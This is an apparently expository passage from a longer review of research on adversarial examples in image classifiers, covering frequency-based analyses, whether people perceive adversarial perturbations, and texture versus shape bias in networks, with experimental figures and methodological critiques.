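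The shifted-label experiment limits what superposition can explain by itself. Suppose an attack makes a network answer "cat" by slightly activating features for stripes and wheels, only because that network stores them in directions that overlap with "cat". A second network trained on the result would learn to associate stripes and wheels with cats. This would help it recognise real cats only if the association also held in photographs. Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but the combinations must also indicate the right class on ordinary images. That is plausible if, as Stevinson and colleagues argue, correlations in the data decide which features overlap. The two explanations would then describe the same process at different levels. The data would determine which weak patterns are worth learning and which occur together, and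 the network's limited room would determine how they interfere.

Interference peculiar to one network, by contrast, would fool that network, but another network would learn nothing from it about the true classes, as with the adversarial bugs that Nakkiran constructed. Separating the two contributions in a real classifier would require changing the amount of superposition while keeping the data and the learned features the same. Stevinson and colleagues come close to this by using narrow layers, but a narrower layer may also change which features the network learns.

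## What do these patterns look like in natural images?

Attacks generated the perturbations in the earlier experiments, so they are only indirect evidence of what a non-robust feature looks like in an unaltered photograph. Researchers have mostly looked for such features by their spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image.

Any digital picture is a sum of striped wave patterns. Low-frequency waves have wide stripes that repeat only a few times across the picture, and they carry the coarse shading, such as a light sky above a dark field. High-frequency waves repeat every few pixels. They carry fine detail, such as single hairs, the weave of a cloth or the sharpness of an outline. The Fourier transform, written F, calculates the strength and position of every wave in an image x. One can then split the image in two:

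x_low = F⁻¹( M · F(x) ) and x_high = x − x_low

Here M keeps the waves with up to r cycles across the picture and deletes the others. A low-pass filter outputs the blurred picture x_low, and a high-pass filter outputs x_high. On a picture 224 pixels wide, a low-pass filter with r = 50 removes everything that repeats more often than about once every 4.5 pixels.

### Classifying pictures that look blank

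Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on severely filtered pictures. High-pass filtering left the pictures almost uniformly grey, and the researchers had to stretch the contrast to make anything visible. A classifier still picked the correct class out of 1,000 for 50% of the high-pass pictures, whereas guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Another classifier was right more than 30% of the time on pictures that a low-pass filter had reduced to blobs of colour.

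Ordinary photographs therefore contain a lot of evidence that people hardly see. But these classifiers were trained only on filtered pictures, so their accuracy doesn't measure how much an ordinary classifier relies on fine detail. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows eight CIFAR-10 images for which an ordinary ResNet-18 relied almost entirely on fine detail. The network classified both the original image and its fine detail alone correctly, but misclassified the coarse part, which looks nearly the same as the original to a person.

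They chose those eight images to illustrate the point, and their other results suggest that coarse patterns matter more overall. A network trained only on the coarse parts of images (r = 12) classified 75.2% of ordinary test images correctly, while one trained only on the fine detail did no better than guessing. This is compatible with the ImageNet result because Yin and colleagues filtered the test images in that experiment too. Here, the network trained on fine detail was tested on ordinary pictures, which contain much stronger coarse shading that was absent from its training images.

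### Surface statistics

A Distill comment on Ilyas and colleagues' paper used the high-pass experiment to argue that their hypothesis was a special case of a well-known idea. Researchers who study distribution shift had long held that models fail on new data because they rely on surface statistics, patterns that correlate with the label in one dataset but not necessarily in others. An adversarial attack is the worst possible distribution shift, so the same explanation applies. The comment urged researchers to stop concentrating on tiny perturbations and to test models against many kinds of change.

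Engstrom and colleagues agreed that models should withstand a much wider range of changes, and they welcomed the high-pass result as another example of useful features that make no sense to people. They objected only that the idea had not been so widely accepted, since most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would lose.

Non-robust features seem to be a special case of surface statistics. The lawn behind a dog is a surface statistic, and relying on it will mislead a classifier when the dog is indoors. But no small perturbation can remove the lawn, so it counts as a robust feature under the formal definition, and adversarial training does not teach a network to ignore it.

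The comment went further and argued that adversarial training can make models worse at handling real changes. Its example was fog, where adversarial training supposedly lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. Those figures actually belong to another corruption, the most severe loss of contrast, as the original results in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) show. The drop for fog is about as large. These are the accuracies on corrupted CIFAR-10 images:

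| Corruption | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Low contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6% | 44.2% |
| Fog, average of five severities | 90.4% | 72.7% |
| Shot noise (random speckle), average | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur, average | 51.1% | 80.2% |
| All corruptions, average | 76.3% | 80.9% |

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. Fog and low contrast mainly change the coarse shading, while noise and many kinds of blur change the fine detail. Adversarial training makes a network rely more on coarse shading, so it helps with noise and these kinds of blur but hurts with fog and low contrast. In their tests, the adversarially trained network was also nine percentage points less accurate on clear images, which explains some of the loss in fog.

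But frequency doesn't explain everything. The same researchers trained a network on images with random noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog. Its accuracy in the most severe fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for an ordinary network. Real fog and this noise contain the same waves in the same strengths, but the waves line up differently, which evidently affects the network's accuracy.

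### More than high-frequency noise

Several proposed defences compressed images as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, and they failed. This is evidence against the common description of non-robust features as high-frequency noise, because if that description were right, blurring an image should stop most attacks. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) defends a version of it, arguing that standard models rely on high frequencies and that attackers mainly target them.

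Yin and colleagues mapped a network's sensitivity to different frequencies by adding a single wave of fixed strength to CIFAR-10 images, measuring the error rate, and repeating this for every frequency. A standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. They also found that PGD perturbations made for a standard network were spread about evenly over all frequencies. This may be why the perturbations look like noise, since natural photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies. Perturbations made for an adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency. The researchers predicted that an attacker confined to low frequencies would easily find errors.

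That prediction has held up for vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 succeeded 79% of the time when limited to low frequencies and 82% when limited to high ones.

The frequencies an attack uses also depend on the network and the data. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, passed adversarial images through low-pass filters of different widths. Convolutional networks, such as ResNets, classified up to about 40% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly when the filter was narrow, but none when it was wide enough to let the finer detail through. For vision transformers, the low and middle frequencies alone caused much of the loss in accuracy. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial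 Robustness* (2023) found that CIFAR-10 models are vulnerable at both low and high frequencies, and that the vulnerable frequencies are distributed differently on other datasets. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a standard transformer for ImageNet relies less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, report that clean and adversarial images differ mainly in the low frequencies.

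Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out the middle and high frequencies to protect convolutional networks. But their attacks were not designed to get past a filter, and an attacker who knew about one could search for adversarial changes within the frequencies it lets through. Wang and colleagues also reduced a network's response to fine detail, by smoothing the weights of its first layer. When PGD could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, smoothing raised accuracy from 0.3% to only 8.6%, while an adversarially trained network reached 40.3%. Smoothing also lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 85.6% to 63.1%.

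A classifier can learn from the high-frequency part to recognise half of the pictures in ImageNet. Random noise contains no information about the label, so "noise" is the wrong word even for this part.

### Small parts of things people recognise

Fine detail can look meaningless on its own and still belong to something meaningful. A patch of skin from a dog's nose, cut out and enlarged, may look like nothing in particular, but it is good evidence of a dog. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, use this idea to divide features into three types:

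- Type A features are robust and respond to patterns that people recognise, such as the shape of a dog.
- Type B features are non-robust and respond to small parts of those patterns, such as the texture of the nose or a cat's whiskers.
- Type C features are non-robust and respond to accidents of the dataset that have nothing to do with the patterns people recognise.

Ilyas and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish type B from type C. To tell them apart, Springer and colleagues trained networks on mislabelled adversarial images, so that the networks would learn non-robust features. They then tested the networks on images rewritten to keep only robust features, which they made with the procedure Ilyas and colleagues used for their robust training set. Type C features should be useless on these images, but type B features should still work, because a picture that contains a whole dog also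 contains its nose.

Networks trained with random labels classified 21% to 23% of the rewritten CIFAR-10 images correctly, depending on how robust the model used for the rewriting was. To rule out leakage from robust features, the researchers repeated the test with shifted labels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 11% to 14%, where chance is 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where they put chance at about 11%, it was 22% to 24%.

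The margin on CIFAR-10 is small, and the rewritten images probably still contained some non-robust features, as Crawford and colleagues' robust set did. But their explanation for the non-robust features in that set is nearly the same as this claim. Springer and colleagues conclude only that at least some non-robust features are type B.

They also found that different networks are more likely to use the same features when those features are slightly more robust. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of test images that had been rewritten using another standard network's features. The figure rose to 79.9% when the features came from a network trained to withstand a very small L2 perturbation of 1/16. A dog has many small parts that would each identify it, and two standard networks may rely on different ones. Adversarial examples made for slightly robust networks also transferred better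 to standard networks, especially when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer.

### When the patterns mislead without an attacker

A feature that points to the right answer in 90% of photographs points to the wrong one in the other 10%, even if nobody has tampered with them. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this in a network that locates and names objects. Removing fine detail from the pictures lowered the network's overall score from 35.6% to 27.5%, but the network recognised some objects better in 1,684 of 5,000 pictures.

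In October 2026, *Natural Jammers* reported a search for such cases among the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. It compared the answers of a standard ResNet-50 with those of an adversarially trained one:

| | Robust model right | Robust model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model right | 33,071 (66.1%) | 5,002 (10.0%) |
| Standard model wrong | 2,140 (4.3%) | 9,787 (19.6%) |

The paper uses "jammed" for the 2,140 images that only the robust model got right, and attributes the standard model's errors on them to non-robust features that contradict the label. Across three architectures and two types of perturbation budget, between 4.3% and 5.0% of images were jammed.

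Removing fine detail (r = 50) corrected the standard model's answer on 31.8% of the jammed images, or about 680. The same filter made it misclassify 14.9% of the images that both models had classified correctly, or about 4,900. The selection also favours an apparent recovery, because the standard model got every jammed image wrong before filtering, so its accuracy on them could not fall.

The next test combined the fine detail of a jammed image with the coarse part of an image that both models had classified correctly. If the fine detail were misleading by itself, the standard model should have repeated its wrong answer on the combined image, but it did so in 0.17% of cases. *Natural Jammers* concludes that fine detail misleads a network only when it lines up with the coarse structure of its own image. This is plausible, since a sharp outline consists of waves of many frequencies that line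 up in one place. But the model had correctly classified the image that supplied the coarse part, and the coarse part alone is often enough for a correct answer. To interpret the 0.17%, one would also need to know how often the fine detail of a correctly classified image makes the model give that image's class when combined with the coarse part of another image.

A very small crop changes which images are jammed. After the researchers cut 2% off the edges and enlarged the rest to the original size, 738 of the 2,140 jammed images were no longer jammed, but 873 others were. With an 8% crop, nearly half of the original 2,140 were no longer jammed, but the total was still about 2,290. The researchers infer that small changes redistribute the harm among images without reducing it.

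All of this treats a disagreement between the two models as a sign of non-robust features, but any two networks disagree on some images. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, repeatedly trained a ResNet-50 variant on ImageNet, changing only random choices such as the starting weights. Each network was right about 76% of the time. When one was right, another gave a different answer 5.87% of the time, so a given network is right and another wrong on about 4.5% of all images (0.76 × 5.87%). *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) reports an "error inconsistency" of 8.5% between a ResNet-50 and a retrained copy, which fits about 4% in each direction.

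A second standard network would therefore have produced a "jammed" group of about the same size. But the group that only the standard model gets right, at 10.0%, is more than twice as large as retraining would produce. When the robust model is trained against larger perturbations, this group grows to 16.9% and the jammed group shrinks to 3.6%. These figures are good evidence that fragile features help on ordinary photographs, but they don't show that such features cause more errors than random variation between training runs.

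Chance could also explain why the set of jammed images changes after a crop, if many of them are borderline. The paper found that jammed groups from different architectures usually share under 15% of their combined images, and concluded that the architecture largely determines which images are affected. But that comparison replaces both the standard and the robust model, and retraining alone might have reduced the overlap.

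Some of the apparent errors may be correct answers. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), all five human raters agreed with the model's answer on about 27% of the images that one network had supposedly misclassified. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) examined 2,156 images that contain several objects, and for 650 of them most annotators chose a main object other than the official label. If a photograph labelled "monitor" also shows a keyboard near the edge, a network that answers "keyboard" has not been misled by an invisible pattern. Cropping out the keyboard might still change the answer to "monitor", which would make it look as if the crop had removed a misleading pattern.

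*Natural Jammers* lacks a baseline comparing two standard models. Researchers could get one by repeating the filtering and cropping on images that one standard network gets wrong and another gets right. If the filter restored clearly fewer than 31.8% of those images, there would be better reason to blame non-robust features for the rest.

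## Can people perceive anything in an adversarial image?

The idea that people don't use non-robust features comes mostly from researchers comparing perturbed images with the originals, seeing no difference that matters, and concluding that the added pattern is meaningless to people. Others have since tested several thousand participants, but their experiments measure different things. People may notice that a picture looks altered without knowing what the alteration represents, or may be able to guess a machine's wrong answer when told that it misread the picture. Neither result shows whether the pattern affects what people see when they just look at a picture and name it.

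*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes an experiment in which 349 people looked at handwritten digits, some of them altered to fool a network. When the distortion was below 14.29%, participants named about 90% of the altered digits correctly, only slightly fewer than for unaltered ones. The paper concluded that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but participants only had to name the digit, and they could have noticed every changed pixel and still named it correctly.

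### Noticing the change

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people 50 bird images each and asked whether each image was perturbed. The images were ten photographs, each shown in its original form and with perturbations of up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255. Participants almost always missed the 1-step perturbations, but they spotted most of the 4-step ones and over 80% of the 8-step ones.

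Since participants missed the smallest changes, they can't have been calling every picture perturbed. The test was fairly easy, though, because they saw examples beforehand and then saw several versions of the same photograph. People did worse in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which used portraits perturbed to stop image generators from learning a person's face. They were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. In *Adversarially trained neural representations* (2022), which used very small perturbations, 50 people saw two images for a tenth of a second each and were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

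People who look for a change can often find one at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, at least in larger photographs. The images still count as adversarial examples, because a person may see the change but find it irrelevant to what the picture shows.

### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labeled some pictures and that some of its labels were surprising. Participants guessed the machine's label in seven of the eight experiments and labeled the pictures themselves in the other. The experiments had 1,800 participants in total, who answered at their own pace.

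Four experiments used 48 "fooling images", which were abstract patterns rather than slightly altered photographs. An evolutionary algorithm had developed each pattern until a network gave it a confident label, such as "bagel" for a round golden blob. Another used eight images that look like television static. The other three used recognisable things with visible changes: digits with up to 14% of their pixels altered, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with a misleading texture.

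Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate the average share of pictures on which people and the machine agreed.

| Pictures | Options | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
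| Fooling images | Machine's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Static | Eight pictures for one label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Altered digits | The nine other digits | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
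| Textured objects | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

The last two columns give very different impressions. With 48 labels, anyone who matched the machine on at least two of the 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it on exactly one. If participants had guessed at random, 45% would have counted as agreeing. The actual figure was about 90%, so the effect is real, but the average participant matched the machine on only five of the 48 pictures, and none of the 335 people in those two experiments matched it on as many as half.

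Dujmović and colleagues then looked at how people were guessing. One fooling image contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". That is an easy choice if the alternatives are random. The researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange curve, and they chose competing labels for nine other images in the same way. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones. Each group had 100 people, and chance was 25%.

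How often people agreed with the network depended just as much on which images they saw. For each of the same ten categories, the researchers had a separate group pick the fooling image that looked most like the category and the one that looked least like it. People agreed with the network well above chance on the most similar images and below chance on the least similar ones, though the network was equally confident about both. The researchers also made their own static-like images, and people matched these to the network's labels no better than chance.

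Their last experiment used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labeled the same way. Still, with competing labels, a randomly chosen person and network agreed only about 10% of the time, while two networks agreed over 90% of the time. Patterns that transfer well between networks therefore don't necessarily mean the same thing to people.

The researchers made the test hard by picking competing labels that fitted the pictures by eye, and the below-chance result suggests that some of these fitted better than the machine's own label. But the network chose from 1,000 labels, including all of those alternatives, and still assigned its choice more than 99% confidence. People apparently use the orange curve to rule out unlikely answers, while the network treats something in the image as specific evidence of a volcano. Zhou and Firestone might accept part of this, since they point out that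 a picture can look like a bagel without looking as if it *is* a bagel, and that a network forced to pick a label can't show the difference.

They also doubted that their result would extend to the best-known adversarial example, a picture of a panda that Goodfellow and colleagues altered so that a network called it a gibbon. Such changes are often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. When they are, people are looking at the same picture as before, so their failure to see a gibbon has nothing to do with how they recognise animals. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main difference between people and networks, since networks also fail after obvious changes of colour or pose. That is a fair point about networks in general, but it doesn't settle whether people could use faint patterns that did reach their eyes.

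### A glimpse of a picture

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested recognition in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They showed 38 people photographs for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), then flashed random black-and-white patterns to interrupt further processing. Participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", so guessing would be right half the time. The perturbation was 32 steps out of 255, four times the usual limit. It was visible, but people with enough time would generally still name the right animal.

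The researchers designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and added a layer to each network that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. As a control, they added the same perturbation to images upside down. Flipping the perturbation kept its size and overall appearance but removed almost all of its effect on networks.

People made more errors with the perturbation the right way up than with the control. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data and put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. The original attacks had success rates of 57% to 89% against two networks that weren't used to design them.

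A perturbation could increase errors just by obscuring the cat's ears, which the upside-down version might leave clear. Elsayed and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which neither answer was right. For example, they might perturb an image of an airplane towards "dog" and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. In all three groups of categories, people chose the class the perturbation targeted significantly more than half the time. Obscuring parts of an airplane gives no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat", so the perturbation must have contained something that looked slightly more like a dog.

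Adversarial perturbations can affect people's judgments even without very short exposure. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog comparison with 50 people and no time limit, and the error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with the control. They accept that obscured details may explain some of this difference.

### Comparing pictures without a time limit

Perturbations of 32 steps are much larger than most of those in the earlier experiments on networks. Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, which required a more sensitive test. People looked at two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked. One version of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose the more cat-like omelette, and in others the more truck-like one. Both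 versions show the same omelette, so the omelette itself can't favour either answer.

The 389 participants chose the version that the networks predicted more often than the 50% expected by chance, by 5 to 7 percentage points when averaged over the four sizes. People gave different answers about the same pair when asked different questions, so choosing whichever picture looked more distorted wouldn't produce this result. In a second experiment, 389 people chose which of two cat pictures looked more like a cat. One had been perturbed to look more like a cat to networks and the other less, and the effect was 3 to 5 points. A third experiment, with 396 people, compared a perturbation with its mirror image and again found an effect of 5 to 7 points.

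The smallest perturbation, at 2 steps, is a quarter of the usual budget. In the omelette experiment, people's choices matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, while the choices of a network that the researchers hadn't used to make the images matched it on 85.3%. Chance is 50%, so people were 2 percentage points above chance and the network was 35 points above, or about eighteen times as far.

This is good evidence that the perturbations influence people, but participants made few errors when they had to name single images, even at 16 steps. The two results are compatible because comparing images can reveal an influence too small to change the name someone gives a picture. Lepori and Firestone (2022) make a similar argument about artificial speech commands in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, since people often can't report everything they perceive.

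The researchers also designed the perturbations to fool six networks at once, even after random rotation and rescaling of the image. Such an attack favours patterns that networks share, unlike Nakkiran's method, which is designed to avoid them. The results therefore give no reason to think that people respond to adversarial bugs.

In a further experiment, 396 people compared pairs of images with perturbations of 16 steps, one made with convolutional networks and the other with transformers. They chose the transformer version as more like the target class about 60% of the time. The transformer perturbations had more lines and edges, often along the outlines of objects in the photograph, and people's preference was weakly correlated with the difference in edges. Some of the pattern people respond to may therefore be a very faint drawing of the target class.

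### Changes made with a robust network

Attacks that use an adversarially trained network can have much larger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 119 people one image at a time for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. They perturbed the images using either a standard ResNet-50 or an adversarially trained one, with L2 budgets of up to 30.

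At that budget, perturbations from the standard network hardly affected people and didn't move their answers towards the attacker's target category. Perturbations from the robust network made people choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, within the same budget, had no such effect. Results were much the same for exposures between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

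Gaziv and colleagues call a distance of 30 small because random noise of that size doesn't affect human recognition, and two ImageNet photographs are typically 130 apart. But a perturbation of 30, spread evenly over one of their images, changes each pixel value by about 20 steps out of 255. The usual limit of 8 steps allows a maximum L2 distance of only about 12. The robust network was trained to withstand a distance of 3, so it is also vulnerable at 30. Perturbations had to be roughly twice as large for people as for a second robust network to cause the same amount of disruption.

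The attacks on the two networks had the same size limit, but only the attack on the adversarially trained network affected people much, so size alone can't explain why people ignore ordinary adversarial perturbations. An attack on an adversarially trained network has to alter sturdier patterns than an attack on a standard one, and these patterns are evidently closer to the ones people use.

These images may not count as adversarial examples. If most people see a dog in the perturbed picture, the attack may have drawn a dog instead of hiding a misleading signal. Elsayed and colleagues address this problem for their own images by pointing out that people with unlimited time still recognise the original animal. Gaziv and colleagues' longest exposure was 800 milliseconds, so their experiment doesn't provide the same check. Whether or not the images count as adversarial, the result is evidence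 about changes to features that people already use.

Later studies have used the same approach for other purposes. *L-WISE* (2024) used a robust network to perturb images towards their correct class, which made them easier for people to recognise. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used images near the boundary between two classes to steer the choices of individual people, which may reveal differences between people that don't show up in average results.

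An image can also be changed so that people no longer recognise it but the machine's answer stays the same. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) perturbed CIFAR-10 images so heavily that many looked like coloured noise, yet a network still gave the original label with almost complete confidence. A second network correctly classified only 48.5% of the most heavily perturbed images, so much of what the first network relied on was specific to it. Only five people took part, so the human evidence is limited, but their results also showed a large gap between people and the machine.

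### If people are slightly sensitive

On current evidence, people can sometimes notice adversarial perturbations, can guess some of a model's answers from what the image visibly resembles, and respond slightly to patterns made to fool several standard networks. How much this weakens the idea of "features to models but not to people" depends on what that phrase means.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to people, perhaps because of limits on their eyesight or on what their minds can grasp. But the formal definition doesn't mention human understanding. If people could respond to a non-robust feature, it would be just as fragile, and the results of the experiments with mislabelled training sets would still hold.

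The stronger claim that these features mean nothing to people would have to change. Perhaps people and networks respond to some of the same patterns but give them very different weights. A faint cat pattern might tip a person's choice between two pictures of omelettes, yet be outweighed by the visible evidence when the person has to name the picture. A network that gives the same pattern a much larger weight would label the picture "cat". People and machines would then differ only in degree, for at least some features.

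Another explanation doesn't require people to use non-robust features. Goh found with the random-label set that a perturbation can shift robust features slightly even when it can't reverse them. In a side-by-side comparison, a slight shift in something people ordinarily use, such as an outline, might be enough to produce 52%. People's preference for perturbations with more edges fits this explanation. So does the lack of a targeted effect from Gaziv and colleagues' standard network, although their naming task was less sensitive and they attacked one network instead of several.

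Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by making perturbations that change the answers of several standard networks but leave the activations of an adversarially trained network almost unchanged. If people still chose the predicted version more often than chance, they would probably be using some of the fragile patterns. If the effect disappeared, slight changes to robust features would be the better explanation.

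## Do people and machines rely on the same cues and make the same mistakes?

People respond only weakly to the patterns that attackers add to images. Researchers have separately compared people and networks on images without these patterns, using two methods. Some change a picture's visible cues, such as an animal's outline or skin, and record which cue determines the answer. Others check whether people and networks get the same pictures wrong.

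Neither method directly tests for non-robust features. An elephant's wrinkled skin and the lawn behind a dog both count as robust features. If a network identifies an elephant by its skin and a person identifies it by its outline, they give different weight to evidence that both can detect.

### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known test comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a photographed cat the skin of an elephant. People still see a cat in the repainted picture, but a standard ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with a score of 63.9%, after labelling the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1%.

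The researchers made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images in 16 everyday categories, combining 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The score, known as shape bias, is

N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape is the number of answers that match the category of the shape, and N_texture is the number that match the category of the texture. Answers that match neither don't count.

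People scored 95.9%. The four networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

A network may need only small patches of a photograph to do well on ImageNet. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of the test photographs. To make local patterns useless, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting. On these images, the patch network's score was only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%, so changing the training data alone removed most of the difference between this network and people on the shape-bias test. It was less accurate on ordinary photographs, with the correct class among its five best guesses 82.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% after standard training.

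Katherine Hermann and co-workers investigated the causes of texture bias further in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). Later researchers cite the paper as evidence that texture bias comes mainly from the training goal and from augmentation (random changes, such as blurring, made to training images), and less from the architecture. They also cite it for the finding that a network's inner layers can encode an object's shape even when the shape doesn't determine the network's answer.

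### Problems with the conflict test

Cue-conflict images show shapes more clearly than textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shape in some of the images and the texture in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people's agreement with one another was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. People had recognised almost all of the original texture pictures in the 2018 experiments, so style transfer must have made many of the textures unclear. Someone who can't tell that a surface is meant to be elephant skin is unlikely to answer "elephant", which may account for part of the 95.9%.

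The images may also push networks towards texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture gets much more evidence for the texture's category. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that when the background was blank, the shape bias of ordinary networks rose about as much as it does after training on repainted photographs. Burgert and colleagues also note that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which could have nudged them towards shape.

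The scoring has two further problems. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape bias, 80%, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The test also allows only a few of the labels a network can choose from. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, but "rabbit" isn't a permitted answer, its answer is recorded as "cat". When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 ImageNet labels, convolutional networks named the shape in an average of 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%.

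Their replacement test shows shapes and textures in separate pictures, using ten categories that people recognise by shape and ten that they recognise by texture. A network earns 1 for a picture if it ranks the correct label first among all its labels, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the test averages these scores. For a standard ResNet-50, the texture score divided by the sum of both scores was 0.49, which means no preference, while the old test gives a texture preference of 0.77. Since the pictures, the categories and the scoring all changed, it is unclear which change mattered most. A balanced result is also easier to get when texture identifies half of the categories well and shape identifies the other half well.

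### Preferring a cue and needing it

Even a perfect conflict test would show only which cue has more influence when two disagree, not how much a network depends on either cue in ordinary photographs. Suppose a network gives a category 3 points for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape, then picks the category with the most points. For the cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2. The network will pick the texture's category in every such conflict, so its shape bias is zero. For an ordinary cat, "cat" gets all 5 points. If someone removes the fur pattern, "cat" still has 2 points and every other category has none, so the network is still right.

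To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs and recorded how much accuracy was left. They cut a picture into 3 by 3 pieces and shuffled them to destroy its overall shape, or into 6 by 6 pieces to destroy the shapes of parts as well. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges weakened the texture, and converting the picture to grey removed the colour. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. Here are the results for people and four of the twelve networks, as percentages of their accuracy on the original photographs:

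| | Overall shape destroyed | Local shape destroyed | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, came closest to people in every column but one. The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy when the shuffled pieces were small. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece untouched, so a network that relied on texture alone should have done well. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mostly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this dependence. They acknowledge that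 shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could cause errors for other reasons. They also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with very high confidence, which may have favoured pictures with the patterns that such a network uses.

A more serious problem is that the manipulations weren't equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, a filter much like the one in the experiment left 52% of the texture in place, while shuffling 6 by 6 pieces left only 18% of the shape. Accuracy might therefore fall more after shuffling only because shuffling removed more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture.

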